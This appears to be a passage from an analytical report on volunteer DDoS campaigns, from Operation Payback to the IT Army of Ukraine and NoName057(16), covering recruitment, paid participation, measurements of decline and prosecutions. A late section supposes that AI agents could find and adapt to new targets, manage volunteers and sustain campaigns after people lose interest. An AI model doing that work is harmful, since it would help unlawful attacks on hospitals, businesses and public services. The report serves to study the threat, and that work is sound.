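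As Chen's objection shows, an organiser who replaces willing participants with deceived ones weakens the campaign as evidence that thousands of people are angry. If the aim is only to overload a website, deceived participants are just as useful. An organiser who used AI to imitate a crowd would face the same problem with evidence once someone found out.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

The best-known campaigns before 2022 had anonymous or little-known organisers, but the IT Army of Ukraine was organised by a government minister. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, announced on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter that Ukraine was creating an "IT army". *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022) traces the idea to Yegor Aushev, a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur who pitched it to Fedorov after the invasion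 began.

In his posts in Ukrainian, Fedorov asked for developers, designers, copywriters and marketers, and promised "tasks for everyone". The posts directed people to a channel on Telegram, a messaging app where one account can broadcast to any number of subscribers. All three posts misspelled the channel's name, so someone had to set up a redirect. The first task, which had little to do with design or copywriting, was to attack 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites by any means subscribers liked.

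The channel peaked at 307,186 subscribers on 27 March, a month after the announcement, but the organisers were not ready for them. An insider who goes by Ted recalled in The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks* that at first "nobody really knew why it was created".

At first, the IT Army of Ukraine's channel didn't recommend a program to use. Volunteers downloaded whatever they could find and clicked on malicious links that others had posted in the group's chat. Soesanto (2023), in *Ukraine's Counter-Hybrid Campaigns in Cyberspace*, thinks the IT Army could have collapsed at this point. Its organisers responded with a list of approved tools and simple guides, then a website in April 2022, and eventually a single installer for most of the tools. Making participation easy for unskilled people took a good deal of skilled work.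 CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* describes how the single channel grew into a network of groups, tool developers and data hosts.

Most subscribers did not become regular participants. Ted told Euromaidan Press that 3,000 to 10,000 volunteers were active at any given time, or 1% to 3% of the channel's peak audience. About 50 people ran the critical functions.

The organisers also began to choose targets more carefully. They started with the most famous Russian websites, but later attacked university sites during enrolment and tax services at the end of the filing season, when an interruption would annoy the most people. They favoured businesses and government institutions on weekdays, and cinemas and food delivery at weekends. Volunteers could suggest targets through the website, but Soesanto thinks the organisers planned most of them weeks or months ahead.

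For the first seven months the organisers published the targets on Telegram, where Russian defenders could read them too and used them to make quick fixes. In October 2022 the organisers stopped publishing the targets, and the attack tools began to collect them automatically from a central source. This hid the targets from Russian defenders, but also from the volunteers, who now learned what they had attacked from reports afterwards, which came with screenshots of Russians complaining that a service was down. In July 2023 the channel mentioned only five attacks, and Soesanto could not establish whether there had been others.

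The IT Army's organisers asked volunteers to open accounts with cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, and to give the login details to the group's Telegram bot. Some did, and the targeting team then installed the attack tools and ran everything itself, so these volunteers contributed only an account. This is the nearest precedent for a campaign in which supporters lend an organiser their paid access to an AI model, and it suggests that some people would agree to do so.

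The IT Army gave volunteers scores to keep them interested. Each could get a personal identifier that tracked how much traffic they had sent, and the website listed the week's top fifteen. Soesanto believes the organisers introduced this leaderboard to slow the steady loss of users and to acknowledge some very large contributors, who were probably professionals.

Alongside the public campaign, an in-house team carried out more difficult operations, including a destructive attack on the Russian video site RuTube in May 2022. Anyone could join the public campaign without registering, but the in-house team screened applicants to keep out infiltrators. A form asked about military or intelligence service, experience in testing security, and whether the applicant could give at least ten hours a week. More than 200 people applied within two weeks in March 2023. Those who got through had to complete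 technical tasks that tested their skill and loyalty, possibly without learning which operation the tasks belonged to. The team probably also included Ukrainian defence and intelligence personnel.

Ottis's models contain a trade-off between an open forum, which can grow but lacks skill and discipline, and a closed cell, which has skill but stays small. The IT Army avoided this trade-off by running one of each. It also overcame the forum's lack of discipline by using software to control the target and timing of attacks, even though the volunteers had never agreed to take orders.

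Even so, the group had trouble keeping its numbers up, and its channel had fallen to 172,810 subscribers by July 2023. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that three years into the war the group was still advertising a "simple and effective tool" but needed a way to grow without relying on its traditional recruitment methods.

### NoName057(16) and paid volunteers

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and has gone furthest in making participation routine. Its program, DDoSia, replaced an earlier botnet called Bobik. Recorded Future counted an average of 50 targets a day on the operators' lists between mid-2024 and mid-2025, too many for any volunteer to reasonably follow, let alone evaluate.

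New volunteers register through a Telegram bot and receive a personal key, without which the program gets no targets. The key identifies each volunteer to the server, and Recorded Future thinks it is also meant to hinder researchers. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* reports on an investigation by the Polish-based news outlet Vot Tak and experts from RKS.Global, which found that almost everything is automatic once the volunteer has entered the key and pressed "Start". The program runs on ordinary computers, phones and even routers, and volunteers who get stuck can ask for help in a closed support chat.

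NoName057(16) also pays. Volunteers earn an internal currency called dCoin according to the number of "successful" requests their devices send, and can convert it into cryptocurrency and then into cash. A device that sends 500,000 successful requests in a day earns its owner 50 dCoin. The group pays 2 rubles (roughly 2.4 US cents) for each dCoin, so the day's pay is

50 × $0.024 = $1.20

A volunteer who ran one device without interruption for a month would earn about $36, which is too little to live on. The target is realistic, since a single device can send hundreds of thousands or even millions of requests a day. At this rate, a thousand volunteers would cost the organisers only about $1,200 a day and send half a billion requests.

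Even this small payment could sway someone who is undecided. The supporter in the earlier example, who valued joining at 19 cents and the trouble and risk at $1, would gain by joining if paid $1.20. The payment is also the kind of reward Olson thought large groups needed, because it depends on what each volunteer's own device sends.

Volunteers can earn more by running the program on several devices or by using referral links to recruit others, including friends an organiser would never reach. The group also uses military-style ranks, from private through sergeant and colonel up to "General Dosi", and calls the campaign a "patriotic online game".

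The campaign's advertisements on Telegram offer money and appeal to patriotism. Some promised that people could "learn hacking in 15 minutes", and others offered a reward for helping Russia "on the information front". None of the advertisements Vot Tak reviewed mentioned that DDoS attacks are a crime, including in Russia, so the people who answered them may have known less about the risks than the FloodNet protesters did. The campaign continued after Operation Eastwood, a July 2025 police action against it, and was still claiming about 300 successful attacks a month in early 2026.

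### What recurs

Nearly all these campaigns needed an event to set them off, such as the removal of a statue, the blocking of donations or an invasion. Imperva found that Anonymous mostly reacted to events and much less often announced campaigns without one. Its threats against Facebook and Mexican drug lords came to little or nothing. Wartime organisers have less trouble finding an occasion. NoName057(16) has timed attacks to coincide with the Danish local elections of November 2025, the 2026 Winter Olympics and new packages of military aid for Ukraine. Organisers can also exaggerate a provocation or be wrong about it, as in the Aiplex case.

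The tools kept getting simpler, and by 2012 taking part could require only a click. Organisers had therefore removed the need for skill in flooding attacks about a decade before AI agents existed. An AI system that helps an unskilled person run LOIC would add almost nothing. It could make a larger difference in attacks that still require skill, like the attempted data theft that Anonymous left to its 10 to 15 hackers.

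A small number of people chose the targets in most of the campaigns, as was already the case with FloodNet. Over time, participants lost knowledge of the target and the chance to refuse it. FloodNet's supporters knew which site they were protesting against, while the IT Army's volunteers might not learn the target until the next day. This change made crowds faster and more obedient, but it also made everyone in a campaign depend on a central server or channel.

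Operation Payback's participants could watch famous websites go down and chat rooms fill up. Later campaigns added public scores. The IT Army introduced personal totals and a weekly ranking, and NoName057(16) awarded money and ranks based on such totals. These scores measure traffic, which a volunteer can increase by leaving more devices switched on, even if the attack doesn't disrupt the target. They may therefore keep people taking part in attacks that achieve very little.

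## Measurements and interviews: what the crowds achieved and why people left

Subscriber counts and leaderboards come from organisers, who want their campaigns to look large. Researchers have tried to check these figures against traces of the attacks, and have asked some attackers why they joined and stopped.

### Six months of attacks on Russia and Ukraine

The most detailed measurements come from the first months of the war in Ukraine. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) compared three sets of records from January to June 2022, a period starting about two months before the invasion.

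The first set covers defacements, in which an attacker breaks into a website and replaces a page with a message. Defacers report their successes to public archives, which they treat as a hall of fame. The researchers collected about 358,000 reports from five archives and kept 274,963 after removing duplicates and reports they could not confirm.

The second set covers 1.7 million reflected DDoS attacks. In a reflected attack, the attacker sends requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers' much larger replies go to the victim. The researchers used about 50 decoy servers, which recorded each intended victim but could not identify the attacker.

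The third set consists of 441 announcements from the IT Army of Ukraine's Telegram channel, with about 58,000 replies. The researchers also interviewed two defacers, from teams associated with opposite sides of the war.

Defacers shifted to Russian websites within hours of the invasion. Russian sites accounted for 0.6% of the world's recorded defacements the day before and 14.5% on the day of the invasion. The 14.5% was only 209 websites, though, and one person defaced 178 of them in a single wave. The number of people defacing Russian sites peaked at 22 two days later, compared with a peak of nine for Ukrainian sites. Defacements in both countries returned to normal levels after about two weeks.

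DDoS attacks rose about a week after defacements did and lasted longer. The decoys recorded 1,137 Russian victims on 6 March and 1,296 Ukrainian victims on 31 March. After about a month of heavy activity, the numbers fell sharply.

A few people did most of the defacing. After the invasion, the ten most active defacers carried out 54% of the attacks on Russian sites, and the most active alone carried out 23%. On 25 May, someone broke into a single server that hosted 760 websites, which led to far more defacements than there were on the day of the invasion. The number of defaced sites is therefore a poor measure of how many people took part or how much effort they made.

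Most of the victims had little to do with the war. Defacers typically scanned for any site with a Russian or Ukrainian address that had a common, unrepaired flaw. Of the 5,899 defacements in the two countries, 46% carried only a signature or greetings to friends, and under 7% supported either side in the war. Some attackers supported the country whose sites they defaced, including one who left the message "I have secured this domain, I love Russia" on a Russian website.

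The IT Army's target lists had almost no influence on defacers. Vu and colleagues extracted 3,845 targets from the channel, and only 59 (1.5%) matched a defacement, none of them on the day the organisers posted the target. The lists overlapped much more with DDoS attacks. Of the 2,291 targets that were IP addresses, 707 (31%) appeared among the victims the decoys recorded.

### How much the sensors missed

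A match shows only that somebody attacked an address, not that a volunteer did it or that the site went down, so the 31% is not the IT Army's success rate. People who hired a DDoS service may have chosen the same well-known Russian addresses independently. Same-day matches, which are better evidence that attackers were following the list, never exceeded 22 in a day.

The figure could also be far too low, because the decoys record only reflected attacks. A volunteer who runs a flooding program usually sends traffic straight to the target, so it never passes through a decoy. The 1,584 promoted addresses without a match may have had anywhere from zero to thousands of attackers.

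This gap seriously weakens the study's conclusion that the channel contributed little to the attacks on Russia. The decoys mostly measured customers of DDoS-for-hire services, so they can't show how much the IT Army's own volunteers did. Vu and colleagues also did not try to measure how many promoted sites went offline for long, though they found that some did, including that of Russia's constitutional court.

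The conclusion that people lost interest is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the decoys alone. The defacement archives show the same decline, and views, emoji reactions, forwards and replies all fell on the IT Army's channel. Attack instructions that the organisers posted on 9 March drew 240,000 views and 421 replies from 197 people. Similar posts between mid-May and late June drew about a quarter as much engagement.

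Even so, engagement with a channel measures participation imperfectly. One of the IT Army's tools already collected the day's targets automatically, so people who ran it had less reason to open Telegram. Part of the fall in reactions may therefore be due to better software.

Volunteers' direct traffic is rarely observed, but a Czech university's security team found that hundreds of the university's users launched DDoS attacks against Russia for a week after the invasion, in a report that Vu and colleagues cite. This is consistent with brief enthusiasm, though one university is a small sample.

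The combined evidence shows fairly convincingly that most casual supporters and petty criminals drifted away within weeks. There is much less evidence about the few thousand people who, according to the IT Army's insider, remained active.

### The same pattern in Gaza

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025), in *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, repeated the measurements for the four months after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. They counted 1,791 defacements of Israeli sites by 439 people, with a peak of nearly 140 in one day. After three weeks only about five defacers were still active. The top ten defacers carried out 56% of the attacks.

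These defacers expressed stronger political views than those in the Ukraine war. About 31% of the defacements in Israel and the Palestinian territories carried a message supporting the Palestinians, but interest faded just as fast. The study used the same archives as the earlier one and a similar network of decoys, so it can't fill the earlier study's gaps.

The Cyber Army of Palestine tried to copy the IT Army and attracted about 13,000 subscribers on Telegram. Its organisers posted up to 25 announcements a day in the first month and then almost none. Subscribers' reactions also fell, but they had few posts left to react to, so the organisers may have lost interest before the subscribers did.

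### Persistence under central direction

NoName057(16) has kept going for years. Recorded Future counted 3,776 different hosts on the target lists of its DDoSia program between 1 July 2024 and 14 July 2025. Since the lists held about 50 targets on an average day, each host must have come up on about five days:

50 × 379 days ÷ 3,776 hosts ≈ 5

The operators add new targets in two batches on weekdays, one between 8 and 10 a.m. Moscow time and the other at around 2 p.m. Recorded Future concludes that they probably work normal Russian office hours. This suggests that they persist more because it is their job than out of enthusiasm.

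These figures count targets, not successful attacks, and they reflect the organisers' activity more than the volunteers'. In May and June 2022 the IT Army's organisers promoted more targets than before, even though their followers were reacting less. Organisers can therefore list many targets even while the number of volunteers is falling.

Payment may well have helped NoName057(16) keep its volunteers, because it gives people a reason to leave the program running after news coverage fades. But the group also differs from the defacers in having full-time direction, automatic software and a continuing war that prompts new attacks. The target counts can't show how much each of these factors mattered, or how much of the traffic came from volunteers.

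### Who supplied the force

Volunteers' computers were probably a minority of the machines used in Operation Payback. IT World Canada's *Online activists used 30,000-node botnet in PayPal attack* quotes Sean-Paul Correll of the security company Panda Security, who observed over 3,000 computers in the voluntary botnet and knew of a criminal botnet of 30,000. If every machine in both botnets took part and all were equally powerful, volunteers supplied about one-eleventh of the attack's power.

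The organisers seem to have realised they needed help. Dark Reading's *Botnet Operators Set To Join Operation Payback* reports that they tried to attack several companies at once, found they lacked the resources, and decided to concentrate on PayPal. A researcher from Imperva watched them ask botnet owners in the chat room to donate their networks. Some offered networks of 30,000 and 100,000 machines, although the offers do not prove that the machines existed.

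Some of the extra force may have come from a second crowd, the owners of small botnets. Faisal Khan, a denial-of-service specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor he believed that many people with botnets of 250 to 500 machines were lending a few hours of their time. Ten of them could have matched all the volunteers Correll observed. They were more skilled than the average participant, but none of them was individually essential.

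Gabriella Coleman studied Anonymous from 2008 to 2013. In *Anonymous in Context* (2013), she writes that a select number of participants did the technical work with botnets, and that the mass participation "may not have been technically necessary". According to a review excerpted by LinuxSecurity, Parmy Olson found in her book *We Are Anonymous* that one hacker took down PayPal's site with a botnet.

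These accounts draw on different kinds of evidence, including a security company's observations and interviews with participants. They differ on how many botnet owners were involved, but in all of them, volunteers alone did not bring PayPal down. Even with the botnets, the attacks did limited damage. PayPal's main website was unavailable for at least several hours, but the company said the attacks had no significant effect on payments.

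Accounts conflict about the attacks that followed Megaupload's closure in 2012. Coleman writes that Anonymous relied on its own or rented botnets and did not ask the public to take part. Yet members were spreading links that drew bystanders into the attack. Both could be true if the botnets generated nearly all the traffic and the links mainly let Anonymous claim more participants.

NoName057(16) has built its own botnet. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that the botnet had several hundred servers and the group had about 4,000 supporters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*. If there were 400 servers, each would need to send only as much traffic as ten volunteers' devices to match the entire crowd. A server in a data centre could probably do that easily, and it stays online when volunteers shut their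 laptops. Defenders nevertheless stopped the group's attacks on Swiss and Dutch targets, including one during the June 2025 NATO summit, without substantial interruptions.

The volunteers may still have some technical value. Requests from thousands of ordinary home connections look like those of real visitors, so they can be harder to block than traffic from a few hundred servers. No public measurement shows how much this matters for DDoSia.

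### Two groups and a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and groups sympathetic to Iran began claiming DDoS attacks the same day. Radware's *Retaliatory Hacktivist DDoS Activity Following Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion* (2026) counted 107 claims against organisations in the Middle East over three days. Nine groups made these claims, but Keymous+ and DieNet made 68% of them. The same two made 52% of the 149 claims worldwide.

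Radware, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, treats these claims as evidence of what the groups wanted to attack, not of what they achieved. *Al-Qaeda's Cyber Jihad Movement* (Alexe, 2026) instead reports them as attacks, saying that pro-Iranian groups launched 149 within nine hours. But the first claim took nine hours to appear, and the 149 include claims by pro-Russian groups against targets in Europe.

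NETSCOUT's *Keymous+ Threat Actor Profile* confirmed 249 attacks by Keymous+ between February and September 2025. The traffic in each attack appeared to come from more than 42,000 internet addresses on average, but this isn't good evidence of an enormous crowd. NETSCOUT, which monitors traffic for internet providers, found that most of the addresses were probably forged and that the group used compromised devices and DDoS-for-hire services. Advanced Television's *Telcos face growing cyber threats tied to political unrest* reports that DieNet also used hired services.

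Keymous+ may even be in the business of selling attacks. Radware's *Keymous+* describes a post in which the group invited people to join EliteStress, a service that sells attacks for between €5 a day and €600 a month. The group's targets follow no consistent political line, and its announcements often read like advertisements, for which a war gives such a group an opportunity to show customers what it can do.

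The prices also show that an organiser hardly needs a crowd to generate traffic. At DDoSia's rates, a thousand volunteers running one device each would cost about $36,000 a month. EliteStress's most expensive subscription costs a small fraction of that, although it doesn't buy the same kind or amount of traffic. An organiser who still recruits people probably wants something else from them, such as publicity, political legitimacy or cover.

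### Why people joined

Coleman's fieldwork is the closest study of the people in such a crowd. Coleman conducted interviews and spent long periods in the chat rooms where Anonymous planned its campaigns. The main finding about motive in *Our Weirdness Is Free* is that amusement and politics were difficult to separate. Members wanted "lulz", or laughs, usually at someone's expense, and many also cared about censorship.

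People took part for mixed reasons from the start. In February 2008 more than 7,000 people in 127 cities joined street protests that Anonymous had called against the Church of Scientology. Coleman found that many knew very little about Scientology. Some came out of mischief or curiosity, and many took a rare chance to meet others from an anonymous message board. Most had no plans for further activism, but enough stayed to keep a movement going.

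By early December 2010, the chat rooms behind Operation Payback had gone quiet, and the organisers were worried about losing support. The dispute over WikiLeaks brought 7,000 new arrivals to the rooms within days, though some were automated accounts. Coleman argues that Anonymous can use a surge of support and make it larger, but can't keep it from ending.

Coleman acknowledged to University Affairs that, with so much deception around, a researcher is "partially, but not entirely sure, what's truthful". The fieldwork also gives more weight to people who spent months in the chat rooms than to those who ran a program for one evening and never came back, although the second group was probably much larger.

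Surveys and police interviews reach other people. In *Examining Willingness to Attack Critical Infrastructure Online and Offline*, Holt and Kilger (2012) asked students in the United States what they would be willing to do against their own government or a foreign one. Only a minority said they would attack computer systems. Their answers about an imagined conflict don't show what they would do in a real one, or for how long. The UK National Crime Agency's *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on conversations with young offenders and people on the fringes of offending. Many cared less about money than about completing a challenge and impressing their peers, and they thought the police were unlikely to catch them. The study covers young cybercriminals in general, and few of them may have joined a political crowd.

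### Why people left

The two defacers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed said they stopped because they had run out of easy targets and lost interest in the war. "I join fast and leave fast", one explained. One also became afraid of arrest after the press reported the attacks widely, and noticed that others were giving up. That last reason reverses the process in Granovetter's model, in which people join because others have joined.

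Lack of recognition was another grievance. One interviewee said the IT Army's volunteers carried out most of the attacks but "get no credits", and some friends had switched to the Russian side because they felt badly treated. The most prolific defacers mostly ignored the war because they were busy making money.

Two people can't represent a whole community, and these two had reasons to exaggerate their importance. Neither was active in the IT Army's channel, so their boredom doesn't explain why its volunteers left. Their teams, with three and ten members aged 15 to 26, made money from cybercrime and were more skilled than the typical flood participant. Their account is still useful because it closely fits the timing of the defacements.

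Large numbers of willing beginners can be a burden to the few skilled members, who sometimes left because of it. In 2011 several hackers broke away from Anonymous to form a small group called LulzSec. One told Coleman that so many people had sent private messages offering to help with an operation that the hackers decided to go and have fun instead.

Fear of the law seems to have played a small part in people's decisions to join, partly because the later campaigns seldom warned recruits frankly about the legal risk. Some recruits to Operation Payback worried instead that the downloadable attack program might be malware, and the browser version suited them, according to Dark Reading.

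### Which limits an agent could remove

AI agents could help most with the shortage of targets. The defacers' tools worked only on sites with common flaws, and the IT Army's organisers increasingly recycled old targets. An agent could examine many sites, adapt its method to each, and suggest new targets every day. This might also shift attacks from random businesses to organisations that matter to the conflict.

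Agents could do much of the organisers' work of managing people, such as sorting offers of help and assigning tasks that suit each person's abilities. With such help, LulzSec's founders might have found the crowd more useful and less tiresome, but they might equally have given the tasks to the agents and ignored the volunteers.

Agents would help less with the lack of force, because people who want more traffic can already rent it through a simple menu. The fear of arrest would probably remain too.

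Agents could also take away some of what people enjoyed. Defacers wanted to impress their rivals, and members of Anonymous liked being part of something absurd and exciting. If software does the work, rivals may be less impressed and taking part may be less exciting. But a beginner who could never have defaced a website alone might be delighted to put their name on one.

Boredom would matter less if AI agents kept working after participants and organisers lost interest. The Cyber Army of Palestine faded when its organisers stopped posting, but an agent could have kept choosing targets and writing announcements for as long as someone paid for the model.

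## Police and court records: who was identified, who was punished and what it changed

Guides for Operation Payback's recruits said the risk of arrest was close to zero. The police charged only a small fraction of participants, but they could have identified most people who joined from home. They have had much more trouble reaching the people who organise and pay for such campaigns.

### Tracing the participants

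Attribution gets harder as investigators move from identifying computers to identifying their users, the organisers and any government backing them. Traffic records show which computers took part. To link a computer to a person, the police need the internet provider's customer records and usually the computer itself. To find an organiser, they need chat logs, payment records or an informant, and showing that a government backed the organiser may require intelligence sources.

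In December 2010, researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands examined LOIC, the program most of Payback's volunteers used. They found that it did not hide the sender's internet address, which the target's server would normally record and the sender's provider could match to a customer. They compared using it to swamping someone with letters that have the sender's real home address on the back of each envelope (Prince, 2010, *WikiLeaks Supporters Behind Operation Payback Traceable, Researchers Report*). Users could have hidden their addresses with an anonymity network such as Tor, but newcomers who trusted the guides had no reason to.

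The police also had time to investigate. According to Neowin's *Operation*, internet providers kept up to six months of traffic data, which investigators could subpoena. Dutch police acted sooner, arresting a 16-year-old on 8 December, while the attacks were still going on, and a 19-year-old soon afterwards.

An IP address alone doesn't prove guilt. A family may share one connection, malicious software may have taken over the computer, or its owner may have clicked on a disguised link. These excuses are less believable when the same address appears in several targets' logs. HD Moore of the security company Rapid7 told Prince that anyone in that position would find it hard to avoid being charged, or at least being pressured to expose others.

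PayPal gave the FBI a list of about 1,000 IP addresses that had attacked it, and prosecutors charged 14 people. That is about 1.4% of the list, and under 0.5% of the 3,000 or more computers that Panda Security observed in the volunteer botnet. Prosecutors brought other cases over Operation Payback, but most participants were never charged. Prosecutors probably lacked investigators rather than evidence, since each suspect requires a search, an examination of seized computers and a court case.

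### Organisers and sponsors

The attacks on Estonia in 2007 led to one minor conviction. In January 2008 an Estonian court fined Dmitri Galushkevich, a 20-year-old student in Tallinn, 17,500 kroons (about $1,600) for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. Russia had refused Estonia's request for help with the investigation. In 2009 Konstantin Goloskokov, an activist in the pro-Kremlin youth movement Nashi, publicly claimed that he and some associates had carried out attacks. His claim may be true, but no court has tested it, and an activist might want people to believe it even if it were false.

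Outsiders can also be confident about a group's sponsor with little proof. In October 2024, American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, with running Anonymous Sudan, which many researchers had taken for a Russian front. The group appeared in January 2023 and began flooding Swedish websites with traffic, supposedly because a protester had burned a Quran in Stockholm. It posted partly in Russian, allied itself with pro-Russian hacktivists, and targeted Sweden while that country was trying to join NATO. Many had dismissed its Sudanese identity as a disguise, but it was apparently real. The prosecutors did not allege that Russia directed the group, though the charges don't rule out Russian help.

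The brothers allegedly launched more than 35,000 attacks in about a year with a tool that ran on rented servers. One attack disrupted a Los Angeles hospital, which had to send emergency patients elsewhere for about eight hours. If the charges are right, a very small group working without volunteers did more serious harm than most of the famous crowds.

State backing is central to two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a 33-year-old Ukrainian, that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025. One charges her with supporting the pro-Russian group NoName057(16), and the other with supporting CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR), also pro-Russian. Prosecutors allege that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, founded, funded and directed CARR. They say someone using an alias linked to at least one GRU officer told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that this person's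 organisation paid for CARR's subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire services.

Prosecutors call NoName057(16) "state-sanctioned" and say that its members included employees of CISM, a Moscow organisation that Russia's president set up in 2018 and that officially monitors online safety for young people. These employees allegedly helped write the DDoSia program and built the network behind it. European police identify CISM's director and deputy director as the group's main coordinators. Both men deny this, according to The Moscow Times.

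The smaller of the two groups, CARR, allegedly did the physical damage because it got into industrial controls, which takes access rather than a large number of participants. CARR had 75,000 followers on Telegram but, at its largest, only a little over 100 members, some of them juveniles. Prosecutors say it broke into the controls of American water systems and spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, and that it caused an ammonia leak at a meat plant in Los Angeles. NoName057(16) mobilised thousands of volunteers and mainly took websites offline.

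Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases. The court scheduled the NoName057(16) trial for 3 February 2026 and the CARR trial for 7 April. The maximum sentence is five years in the NoName057(16) case and 27 years in the CARR case. The prosecutors' account of the Russian state's role remains an allegation until a court has tested it.

The US government has also offered up to $10 million for information on people associated with NoName057(16), and up to $2 million for information on those associated with CARR. The rewards suggest that investigators still want information from insiders, though they may already know who the organisers are and be unable to arrest them, because Russia does not extradite its own citizens. US authorities got custody of Dubranova because another country handed her over.

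### The offences

American prosecutors mostly use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes making a system unavailable, so a flood of traffic qualifies even if the website recovers fully an hour later. The offence generally becomes a felony if victims lose at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to the attack.

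As in the earlier worked example, one participant's traffic rarely decides whether a website goes down. To convict someone of conspiracy, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant agreed with others to commit the crime and that one of them took a step towards it, but not that the site would have stayed up without the defendant's traffic.

In 2005 a British judge threw out a case against a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails, reasoning that an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court reversed the decision, and Parliament then rewrote the relevant section of the Computer Misuse Act. The section now covers any unauthorised act by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

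All these offences require knowledge, so people who unwittingly opened a page that ran LOIC had generally committed no crime. A DDoSia volunteer's case could be harder to decide, because the volunteer knows that the program attacks websites but not which ones. But volunteers who have agreed to attack whatever the organisers choose would have trouble arguing that they intended no attack.

### What the courts did

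Thirteen of the "PayPal 14" pleaded guilty in California in December 2013. Most admitted a felony and a misdemeanour, and prosecutors agreed to drop the felony if the defendants stayed out of trouble until sentencing. Most were therefore likely to end up with a misdemeanour conviction and having to pay PayPal, after facing a possible long prison sentence for nearly three years.

British courts were harder on people they considered organisers. In January 2013 a judge in London sentenced Christopher Weatherhead, a student who had helped to run Payback's chat rooms, to 18 months in prison. Ashley Rhodes received seven months and Peter Gibson a six-month suspended sentence. Jake Birchall, who was under 18 at the time of the attacks, received a youth rehabilitation order and 60 hours of unpaid work. Organisers can therefore sometimes be prosecuted, though these four lived in the country that wanted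 to prosecute them.

PayPal put the cost of the attacks at £3.5 million, although it had said at the time that they had no significant effect on payments. Both statements could be true if most of the money went on staff time and better defences. But it is still hard to tell how much harm the crowd did, because a company that spends more on protection after an attack appears to have suffered more from it.

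In February 2011 Eric Rosol, a truck driver from Wisconsin, ran LOIC for about a minute against a website of Koch Industries, an American conglomerate. The site was down for about 15 minutes, and the direct loss was less than $5,000. Koch had paid consultants about $183,000 to protect its websites. Rosol pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and in December 2013 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation and ordered him to repay the $183,000.

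Koch would not have hired the consultants if nobody had attacked it, so one can defend the order by arguing that somebody other than the victim should pay. But Rosol was one of many attackers and could not have caused the outage alone. Pierre Omidyar, the chairman of PayPal's parent company eBay, made a similar objection in 2013, when he called for leniency towards the PayPal defendants because he thought it wrong to hold a few people responsible for damage that thousands had done together.

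Penalties like these could deter a rational participant even at low odds. Suppose that 14 in every 3,000 participants face charges, and that each loses $5,000 in restitution and legal fees. The expected cost of joining is

(14 ÷ 3,000) × $5,000 ≈ $23

This is about 120 times the 19 cents that joining was worth to the supporter in the earlier example, and 19 times what DDoSia pays for a day's traffic. People joined anyway, probably because they did not know the risk or gave it little thought. If so, harsher sentences would do little to deter them, because recruits who believe that nobody gets caught have no reason to consider the punishment.

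### Is it a protest?

Many of these defendants saw their actions as a sit-in. Sauter gives the fullest defence of that view, arguing that political speech has moved onto the internet, where companies own almost every space, so there is no equivalent of the public pavement outside a bank. On this view, people without money or access to the press can still get noticed by getting in the way together, as they do when they block a road. Sauter does not defend every flood, and it matters to the argument whether participants know what they are joining and can leave.

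In June 2001 two activist groups called on people to block the website of the airline Lufthansa, which carried deportees for the German government. About 13,000 computers took part in the two-hour protest, which the groups had announced in advance. A lower court in Frankfurt convicted one organiser, Andreas-Thomas Vogel, of inciting others to coercion. In May 2006 the regional appeal court overturned the conviction. It held that coercion required force or a threat of serious harm, that the protesters had used neither, and that they had been trying to influence public opinion.

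The ruling concerned a single offence and did not establish a right to flood websites. In 2007 the German parliament widened the law on computer sabotage so that it more clearly covers such attacks. Peter Testar, the British judge in the Payback case, called it intolerable that people who disagree with an organisation should be free to curtail its activities with such attacks.

Some hackers object to blocking websites on free speech grounds. Oxblood Ruffin, of the hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, has long argued that it silences the site's owner, and that activists who value free expression should not do this even to opponents. Sauter's defenders can reply that a large company has many other ways to speak. That reply is more convincing for Lufthansa than for a small newspaper or a town council.

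The comparison with a sit-in also depends on the size of the blockade reflecting the number of people who care. Omidyar pointed out that LOIC lets one person's computer make hundreds of requests a second, which no individual protester could match on a street. Payback also used criminal botnets. The Electronic Disturbance Theater has a much better claim to have held a protest, because it refused to use a botnet in 1998 and its organisers gave their own names.

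DDoSia's volunteers have a weaker claim to be protesters. They are paid, they often don't know whom they are attacking, and a government may be supporting the people who choose the targets. Some no doubt hold sincere political beliefs, which is a reason for a court to be lenient with them, but that does not make the campaign as a whole a protest by its participants.

### Operation Eastwood

Police in Europe and the United States acted against NoName057(16) between 14 and 17 July 2025. Help Net Security's *Global crackdown hits pro-Russian cybercrime, 100+ systems taken down worldwide* lists the results. Officers disrupted over 100 servers, searched 24 homes (half of them in Spain) and questioned 13 people. They arrested one person in France and one in Spain. Germany issued six arrest warrants and Spain one. The Moscow Times reports a third arrest, in Poland, but the official list records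 only a search and an interview there.

The police also warned participants directly. Eurojust's *Hacktivist group responsible for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in Europe taken down* (2025) reports that the authorities notified 1,100 supporters and 17 administrators that they were criminally liable for their actions. The group had mobilised about 4,000 users, so the warnings may have reached more than a quarter of them. The police sent the warnings through a messaging app, which let them reach people they had not yet identified. It would have been impossible to prosecute 1,100 people in several countries in one week.

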